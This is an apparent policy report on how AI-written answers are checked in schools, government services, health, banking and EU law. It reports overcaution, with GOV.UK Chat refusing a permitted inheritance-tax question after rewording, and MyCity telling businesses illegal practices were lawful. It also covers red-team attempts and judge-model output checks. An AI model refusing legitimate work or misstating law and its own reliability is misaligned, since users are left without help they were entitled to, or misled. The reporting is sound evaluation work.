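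The two largest American school districts acted in September 2026 without waiting for better evidence. New York City barred pupils in preschool through eighth grade (up to about age 14) from using generative AI for one school year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). A small number of high school classes can join pilots, and New York City Public Schools exempts assistive technology provided under a pupil's disability plan. Companion chatbots are banned at every age, MeriTalk SLG reports, but teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons.

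Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on district devices for a year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Software now blocks the tools on pupils' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Los Angeles and New York City, the two largest districts, had also blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and both were reconsidering within months.

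New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). He slightly overstates the case, given the gain among American middle school pupils, but he is right that independent evidence of lasting benefit is scarce. The study that found this gain found no significant overall improvement on a later test, and Google helped to run the LearnLM trial.

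The evidence of harm is also weak for the children the ban covers. The Turkish pupils were in high school, where New York still allows some use, and the harm came from the chatbot without safeguards. A ban on all generative AI also removes tutors that have safeguards. Judging by the Turkish results, pupils would lose little by giving up GPT Tutor, because it did not improve their later grades. But the LearnLM results suggest they could lose something if written hints replaced an AI tutor with safeguards.

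A block on school devices has no effect on a phone at home. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 54% of American middle and high school pupils said they used AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. One study in the Stanford review suggests that such use may lead students to practise less and do worse in tests. After ChatGPT's release, students on a maths platform spent less time on practice problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They also did relatively worse on the easily pasted problems in supervised tests.

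Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York is turning off AI features in 38 programs its schools already use, but that the city had not named the programs when it announced the ban. Officials also admitted that they had little data on how much AI the schools were using, so it will be hard to tell what a year without it has changed.

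## Government communications: what a check must establish

A New York parent who wants to know whether the school AI ban covers her son's reading program has to ask the city. If a bank gave her a wrong answer, she could move her account, but she cannot choose another government. The body that answers her also makes or enforces the rule, so she is entitled to expect it to know the rule.

People act on official answers, so a wrong answer can harm them. Someone wrongly told that a gift is tax-free may make the gift and then receive a tax bill. An error is harder to notice when it stops someone from claiming a benefit. A pensioner wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply, so no official sees her case and she has no reason to complain.

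### What an official answer has to get right

| Test | A reply that fails | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with current law and guidance | Gives last year's income limit | The guidance now in force, and someone to notice where it departs from the law |
| It is complete | "You keep the payment", with no mention of other income | A list of the conditions for each entitlement |
| It fits the place and the date | Gives a taxpayer in Scotland the English income tax rates | Where the person lives, and which year the question concerns |
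| It is politically neutral | Calls a new limit "long overdue" | Judgement, and replies to matching questions from opposite political sides |
| It is in plain language | Writes "emoluments" instead of "pay" | A word list and a limit on sentence length, then real readers |
| It is equally good in every language | The Polish version loses the word "unless" | The same questions in each language, and fluent speakers to mark the replies |
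| It does not seem to decide the person's case | "You qualify" | Judgement about whether the reply explains the rule or applies it |

Most of the source material is public, as it is for court filings. But guidance simplifies the law, so a reply can match the guidance and still be wrong for someone whose situation the guidance leaves out.

Neutrality is difficult to test from a single reply because a partisan sentence can be true. "The government raised the limit to help hard-working families" may be accurate, but it sounds like campaign material. A tester learns more by asking for the case for a policy and, separately, the case against it, then comparing the replies.

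### How GOV.UK Chat writes an answer

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, released it quietly in the GOV.UK phone app in March 2026 and launched it officially on May 14. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

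The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a check that blocks inappropriate questions before the system drafts anything. A language model also acts as a router. It decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer, and chooses from a fixed set of ways to respond. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user what they mean.

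The system then searches about 80,000 pages of guidance on GOV.UK. It leaves out pages that contain personal information and splits the others into sections, keeping each section's headings to give the model context. The search matches meaning rather than exact words, so it can find the page on the Winter Fuel Payment when someone asks about a "heating payment". A second ranking favours more current and relevant types of document.

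The model has instructions to use only this guidance, write in GOV.UK's style and cite its pages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model may give a partial answer. The draft goes through a final check before the user sees it.

The system has no access to anyone's tax or benefit records. It can explain the rule for people in Scotland, but it has no information about whether the user lives there unless the user says so.

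### Why GDS chose one judge call

The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the final check after testers trying to make the chatbot misbehave got answers that the developers did not believe better instructions could prevent. In July 2024 the team compared three designs, which it recorded in *Output guardrails* (2024).

The team chose to put every rule into one prompt and send each draft to GPT-4o once. One alternative was to call a judge model separately for each rule. This would have shown which rule a draft broke, but it would have been slower and more expensive, and could have exceeded the supplier's usage limits. The team also considered training a model for the task, which they expected to be accurate, but this would have required a large set of examples and further training later.

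The team knew that a long, complicated prompt is more likely to fail and that a single verdict is harder to explain. They chose the single call partly because it did well in tests and partly because of the pilot's deadline. Stopping work on the trained model meant that nobody would have evidence to compare the two. The team also put off the question of whether the order of the rules affected the verdict. *LPG* has since found that it can.

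The record focuses particularly on false positives, because blocking sound answers would make the chatbot less useful. It treats missed problems as acceptable because the pilot was closed. That was reasonable for a limited trial, but it no longer applies because anyone with the app can use the chatbot. GDS has since replaced the OpenAI models with Anthropic's Claude.

### What "90% accurate" means

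GDS judges each new version by six criteria, and tries to improve at least one without making any of the others worse:

- **Groundedness:** the answer strictly follows the guidance that the search retrieved.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
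- **Reliability:** the chatbot performs consistently.
- **Reputational safety:** the chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content.

An answer can be grounded and still wrong if the search retrieves a page about the wrong benefit. Neither neutrality nor equal quality across languages has its own criterion, though a partisan answer would presumably fail on reputational safety. According to the consumer organisation Which?, the chatbot doesn't offer translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. That avoids answers of unequal quality, but people who read little English may turn to a relative or a general chatbot instead.

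In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest, so the share of faulty answers fell by more than half. GDS attributes the improvement partly to better underlying models. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds on average.

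The operator produced these figures itself, using expert assessors and automated tools. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the assessment also included "independent evaluation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that covered two parts of a three-part question failed. GDS says that answers often failed for this reason. The 10% therefore includes answers that were correct but incomplete, and it does not separate harmless omissions from those that cost the user money. Assessors also checked answers only for agreement with GOV.UK, not with the law.

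If the 90% applies only to questions the chatbot answered, out of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 got an accurate answer, nine got a faulty or incomplete one and 12 got none. The government hopes to reduce calls to its helplines, which receive more than 100,000 a day, and cites research suggesting the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. If 50,000 questions a day moved to the chatbot, it would give about 4,400 faulty or incomplete answers at these rates. Helpline staff also make mistakes, so a fair assessment would compare the chatbot's error rate with theirs.

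The pilots also included 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful or inappropriate answers, and GDS says all of them failed. With that many attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the count excludes any attempts that nobody recognised.

Users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. They also liked seeing the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest, but GDS would have to redesign some of its checks to allow this, because the final one examines a finished draft. GDS could check and release one paragraph at a time, but an accurate paragraph can mislead users if the model has yet to write a condition that applies to it. The chatbot most often falls short on completeness, which software can judge only when the answer is finished.

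### Outside tests since the launch

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest must file a tax return. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said the gift would not incur capital gains tax, a tax on the increase in an asset's value. The law generally treats a gift as a sale at the market price, so the giver may owe a large sum.

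A groundedness test might miss such an error. Suppose the search returned guidance on gifts between spouses, which are usually free of this tax. A judge model comparing the draft with that page could overlook the difference between a sister and a wife, particularly if the draft mentioned only "a gift to a family member".

LITRG also posed as someone with a pension of £33,000 and asked, "Do I need to give you back my heating payment?" The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, but the question gave only the pension. The reply later suggested checking whether income was over the limit and linked to the right page, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed both.

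That reply also fails the test about deciding a person's case. GDS says the chatbot does not attempt to give advice, yet it told someone who had described her own finances that she owed nothing. Her words "give you back" suggest she thought she was writing to the department that paid her.

The chatbot also refused questions it should have answered. A writer for Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the chatbot refused twice. On her third attempt, she got a message that the response did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines, meaning that it might be unclear, misleading or a form of professional advice. Rewording the question did not help. A list of the gifts and allowances that the law exempts would have answered her question without recommending anything.

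The Which? writer also asked about tax on rent. The chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the deadline for registering, but left out that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses. It also omitted new digital reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000. It explained those rules in detail when the writer asked about them directly, but a landlord who has never heard of them would not know to ask.

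*The Times* published similar complaints from the tax expert Dan Neidle about childcare eligibility and capital gains tax, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot's sources may be part of the problem. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, notes in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the chatbot uses the tax authority's public guidance but not its more detailed manuals.

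LITRG suspected that the chatbot's accuracy on tax questions was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was small. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would give two or more faulty answers in about a quarter of ten-question tests. These tests are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes the chatbot makes than of its error rate.

Without the GDS chatbot, many users would probably turn to general chatbots, and GDS says its own answers questions about government better. The Open Data Institute, which built a benchmark of questions about British public services, reports that current models are highly inconsistent.

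### The chatbot that told businesses to break the law

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, in October 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. The city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked it ordinary questions. It replied that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal, though landlords may refuse vouchers in rare cases (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024).

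Like GOV.UK Chat, MyCity was supposed to draw on official pages, but it still gave these answers. The city's lawyers could have found the problem before the launch by writing 50 common questions with correct replies and comparing MyCity's answers with them. GDS spent almost three years testing prototypes and published its error rate. It also used much newer models, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from testing.

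Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, kept the chatbot running while staff worked on it. The city added a warning not to use the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot replied that it was. Two identical questions about withholding rent also produced replies very different from the one a tenants' lawyer had received.

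The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would accept. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and cited its cost, around half a million dollars, as an example of waste. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by February 4 the city had taken it down and was sending visitors to its main website.

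A city law also requires a new office to assess the algorithms that agencies use and handle complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026, but there was no sign of it in July, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

### Can a citizen rely on a wrong answer?

When MyCity was still new, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned an airline whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information and said, "That can't happen to government," The Markup reported.

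*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose after the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

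A British taxpayer is in a weaker position. Which? explains that someone who follows a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may face a penalty. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, may have to stand by its own wrong advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether the taxpayer acted because of it, and whether they would end up worse off. Which? thinks taxpayers are unlikely to succeed in holding HMRC to the app's answers, because the app repeatedly tells users to check the guidance.

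English case law supports that view. In a leading tax case from 1990, *ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents*, the court required an official assurance to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification" and expected the taxpayer to have disclosed all the relevant facts. Users of GOV.UK Chat will struggle to meet either condition, because it attaches a warning to its answers and asks people not to share personal information.

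American federal law can be even stricter. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Officials gave him a limit based on a rule that Congress had already changed. He followed their advice and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not oblige the government to pay money Congress had not authorised.

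There is a reason to treat the state differently from an airline. Air Canada can give away its own money, but if a government chatbot's mistake could cancel a tax, the chatbot would in effect be changing the law for whoever asked. That argument is much weaker for penalties, which punish carelessness. HMRC could collect the tax but waive the penalty for anyone who can show they followed the government's own answer.

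They may find that hard to show. The app keeps conversations for 90 days, and the government keeps logs for 12 months, separately from users' identities. A landlord who asked about rent in May 2026 can file the return for that tax year as late as January 2028, after both periods have ended. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) also advises users to clear earlier messages when they change the subject, to make answers more accurate, but this deletes the user's copy. LITRG sensibly recommends taking screenshots.

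The warnings also understate the risk. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) refers to a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy", but about one answer in ten does not meet GDS's own standard.

### Truth and neutrality as contract terms

An executive order of July 2025 made truthfulness and neutrality part of the terms on which US federal agencies buy language models. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

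The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles. The agency must at least request the supplier's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as replies to paired political questions, and may need more documents for a model that the public will use. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

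The memo sets no error rate and requires no particular test, so an agency could meet the minimum by collecting documents without reading any of the AI system's answers. Defining bias is also contentious. The order's example of an "ideological dogma" is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), and a test built around that example would check for bias in only one direction. The memo's statement of the principle omits this example.

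Agencies are now putting these rules into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) incorporated the memo into its purchasing guidance in May. In October the Pentagon issued template contract language, which its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, has loosened its wording. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June draft, which still required suppliers to follow the "unbiased AI principles". The final clause mostly drops that term, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately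 and objectively. The clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

A promise to make "reasonable efforts" is weaker than a promise of truthfulness, but a supplier can keep it. If a contract requires constant truthfulness, the agency has to decide which failures to punish.

The GSA clause also lets agencies examine a model's writing more directly, by running automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". They may suspend a model at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a change that makes outputs materially more biased or less truthful. To detect such a change, a supplier would have to ask the model the same questions before and after each update.

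## Existing assurance regimes and what they test

A supplier that tests its own chatbot before and after an update has a stake in the result, so hospitals, banks and government offices would like someone independent to confirm that the controls work. Several assurance regimes could help, but they were mostly designed for other things, such as products that rarely change or statistical models that produce numbers.

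A buyer needs to know four things about any such regime: whether the examiner looks at the training data, the model, the text it writes or the way the company manages its work; whether the examination happens before release, afterwards or both; whether the examiner works for the supplier, the buyer or neither; and whether anyone has to measure how many defective outputs the checks let through.

### Medical device review in the United States

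The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA has classified most AI devices so far as moderate-risk. Their makers usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and generally have to go back to the FDA to change their device.

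The FDA has little experience with devices that write text. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a counterexample, UpDoc, which uses a language model and which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The two accounts may differ only over whether such a product counts as generative.

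Many AI products used in healthcare never go through FDA review. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive said that most companies with generative AI tools stick to uses that medical device rules don't cover, such as administrative work. General chatbots are also outside the FDA's authority.

### A discussion paper, with no rules yet

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, describes a possible approach and includes 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

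Binding expectations may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from decisions about individual products.

The paper places each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the device acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone to act, to taking action with or without a clinician's supervision. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples:

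| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device informs or directs a person | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Says whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| The device acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company can't move its product down the scale by choosing softer words. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output can direct a patient even if it avoids "recommend" and "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A conversation can also begin with general information and move on to instructions, so the FDA would consider the whole exchange.

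### Testing a device like a doctor

Nobody can test an AI system on every question a patient might ask. Medical schools have the same problem with students, so they examine a sample of skills and then supervise the students in practice. The FDA's idea of a "competency-based" assessment follows that model.

The company would first benchmark the device by running it through large sets of test cases. Innolitics describes ten areas that the FDA might cover, and several match faults that researchers have found in medical chatbots. Testers would look for advice that is too reassuring or too alarming, false confidence, and missed drug interactions. They would repeat and reword questions to see whether the answers change. A device that refuses too often would also fail, although few safety tests check for this.

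The company would set the scoring rules and pass marks beforehand, and the graders should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. A judge model could do the grading if it is also independent of both, though it might still make the same errors as the chatbot.

Benchmarks can't show how a device performs with real patients, so the FDA lists five further methods in increasing order of rigour:

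- running the device on past patients' questions;
- running it alongside normal care with its answers hidden;
- having trained actors play patients;
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
- conducting a prospective clinical study, sometimes a randomised one.

A low-risk device might need only the earlier ones. For questions without a single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The choice matters because a device could match the median clinician and still leave out advice that a panel would consider necessary.

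The tests would apply to the finished product, including its output checks. Testing the whole system makes sense because patients see only what it releases, but the result can hide a weak check. Suppose 1% of one chatbot's draft answers are defective and its check catches 90% of those, while 0.1% of another's are defective and its check catches none. Both release about one defective answer in 1,000, so they get the same score. If an update then raises the share of defective drafts to 3% for each, the first chatbot releases about three defective answers in 1,000 and the second releases 30.

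### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. Software could do some of the monitoring, but Hall Render notes that the FDA thinks someone would have to evaluate that software too.

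There is a good statistical argument for relying on monitoring after sale instead of a study before it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a company needs about 3,000 test answers with no dangerous ones, and qualified people must read them all. A popular chatbot writes that many answers in a morning. Innolitics, whose clients would save money if monitoring replaced the study, also argues that a study before sale captures only one version of a model and that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted.

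The objection to relying on monitoring after sale is that the first few thousand patients would be part of the test. Monitoring also works only if someone reads the answers and acts on what they find. The FDA's earlier guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some doubts about whether a device works, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

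Most companies build on a language model they did not train and can't inspect. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers could send it a confidential "master file" covering topics such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and how the developer will announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device company could cite the file without seeing its contents. Submitting a file would not mean the model was approved for any use. It would also be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

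The paper also lacks the figures it would need to serve as a test. Covington observes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each area of the risk grid requires, or which of the three existing device classes it corresponds to. Lenz makes the more basic criticism that the FDA should explain how a company derives its pass marks before it discusses how to run the tests.

### What people told the FDA

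The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the October deadline and shortly after, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device firms. Provider groups want developers rather than doctors to be held responsible for the devices, Vaidya reported, and the AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk.

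The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but says that neither manufacturers nor reviewers could use them consistently yet, because the line between informing and directing is unclear. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also wants tests of specific tasks instead of claims about "competency", which might suggest that a device has a doctor's general ability. Such tests would also help buyers, since a measured rate of missed emergencies is more useful to a hospital than a certificate of competence.

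Patients' groups have tended to ask for more oversight. When the FDA consulted earlier on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, according to MedTech Dive. Luis Gil Abinader of the patients' organisation Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. That would extend oversight well beyond devices.

Who would examine these systems is also undecided. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering independent testers who could hold the test questions and grade the answers. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes an alternative, a public-private national board that could certify clinical AI and withdraw certification. Either arrangement would let testers keep some questions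 secret so that companies could not tune their products to them.

### England's clinical safety standards

England already requires written safety evidence for software in health services, whether or not the software counts as a medical device. Standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both parties must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how severe and how likely it is, and what reduces the risk. Each party then uses this evidence in a safety case to argue that the product is safe enough to use.

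One hazard of an AI scribe might be that its note leaves out an allergy. The manufacturer could list an output check as a control and rate the remaining likelihood as low. The standard requires evidence that the control works, but it doesn't specify a recall figure or a number of test notes. If the team agreed on the "low" rating in a meeting without measuring anything, it is up to a reader of the safety case to notice. The clinical safety officers work for the two organisations that want the product in use, so their examination is not fully independent, though each officer's professional registration is at stake.

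Having two standards brings in local knowledge. A manufacturer can't know that one hospital stores allergies in a separate system that the scribe never reads, but the hospital's officer can.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. It treats AI with a medical purpose as a kind of software medical device under 2002 regulations, according to its *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices declare for themselves that they comply, and an independent approved body assesses all other devices. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats products that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely to be medical devices.

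The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA and companies trial ways of testing real products before the agency writes new rules. The hallucination report describes hallucinations as including factual inaccuracies, invented content and nonsense. A note that leaves out a patient's allergy fits none of these categories, so a manufacturer that tested only for hallucinations would miss omissions, one of the most common dangerous faults in clinical notes. The MHRA also set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on how to regulate AI in healthcare. The 2002 regulations still apply for now, and they set no error rate for generated text.

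### Banks and their models

Banks have the most developed tradition of checking models. For 15 years, American bank supervisors set out their guidance in a letter, SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

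The method is still worth understanding, since a bank could apply it to a chatbot voluntarily. Take a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** experts examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data.
- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares predictions with events. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default and 60 defaulted, it underestimated the risk by half.
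- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank keeps testing as its customers and the economy change.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who have the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. A compliance officer who can comment on a chatbot but can't delay its launch would not meet that description.

Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, is the hardest part of model validation to apply to generated text. A bank can check a predicted default against whether the borrower defaulted, but no later event shows whether a letter about a bond fund was fair and balanced. The bank would have to rely on specialists' labels instead.

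The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates, and it excludes fixed rules. It probably covers a trained classifier that estimates the probability that a bank's letter breaks a rule, but it does not cover the chatbot that writes the letter, the judge model that checks it or the list of forbidden phrases. A bank could therefore comply fully by validating only the classifier.

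The guidance is also weaker than a rule, because supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the footnote, banks should choose suitable controls for generative AI through their own governance. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this for leaving bankers to sort out the problems themselves. The agencies plan a public request for information on generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

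Two parts of the guidance would improve almost any review of a chatbot. Banks should consider whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions and could therefore fail together, as a chatbot and its judge model can. When a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its workings secret, it should still validate the product and compare its outputs with what happened.

### The EU's AI Act

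The AI Act applies its strictest duties to uses it classes as high-risk. All five sectors have high-risk uses, but these are mostly ones in which AI helps to decide something about a person. Much of the everyday writing in these sectors is not subject to these duties.

| Sector | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Medical devices that need an outside body's assessment; sorting emergency patients by urgency | Appointment reminders |
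| Law | Helping a court research or interpret the facts and the law | A law firm's drafting tool |
| Finance | Scoring a person's creditworthiness; pricing life and health insurance | A letter about a bond fund |
| Education | Admissions, marking and detecting cheating in tests | A tutor that explains but does not assess |
| Government | Deciding who receives benefits and essential services | A chatbot that explains the rules |

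A tool that helps a lawyer write a brief is therefore not high-risk, even if it invents a judgment, but a tool that summarises the brief for the judge probably is. The tutor's classification is less certain than the table suggests, because the tutor becomes high-risk if it assesses what a pupil has learned and uses the result to choose the next lesson.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the quality of its training data, keep technical documents and design the system to record events automatically. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. Most regimes require nothing this close to a published error rate. But the Act sets no minimum and lets the provider choose the measure, so a provider could report that 99% of answers are accurate without reporting how many dangerous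 answers its check misses.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak protection, given that the doctors in Pakistan showed this bias despite their training.

Some transparency duties apply even to systems that are not high-risk. People must be told that they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry could avoid labelling a press release by having an official read and approve it, even if the official read it very quickly.

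Providers of AI systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act assess their own compliance. Medical devices instead go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has appointed to assess products. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, arguing that device law already covers much of what those requirements cover.

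The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as marking students' work and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine has applied since August 2, 2026.

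### Voluntary frameworks

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI. It describes 12 risks, including "confabulation", its term for false content presented confidently, and suggests more than 200 actions. One is to verify the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release and during use. Another is to avoid judging a system's abilities from anecdotes or narrow tests. The guide contains no pass marks, and nobody inspects the organisations that adopt it. It may be most useful as a source of contract terms. For example, a hospital could require a supplier to carry out particular actions and hand over the results.

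A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks whether the company has a system for managing AI: policies, named people in charge, risk assessments, records of testing and a procedure for correcting faults. The auditor reads documents and interviews staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditor usually returns once a year.

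An ISO 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not the text its products write, so a buyer cannot infer from it how accurate that text is. A company that tolerates 5% defective answers, measures 4% and documents everything could earn the certificate, while a company with only 0.5% defective answers but no records could not. The audit is still useful because the auditor can discover, for example, that nobody tests the chatbot after updates.

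### The regimes compared

None of the regimes in this section generally requires a company to measure an output check's recall and false positive rate separately from the rest of the product. England's standards for AI in schools describe in detail what outputs should be like, but they don't require this measurement either.

| Regime | What the examiner looks at | When | Who examines | Measured error rates |
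|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | The finished device and its maker's evidence | Mainly before sale | The FDA | Depends on the device |
| FDA discussion paper, if the agency adopts it | Outputs of the finished device, and the model if its developer files details | Before and after sale | The maker, the FDA and perhaps independent testers | For the whole device, against limits fixed beforehand |
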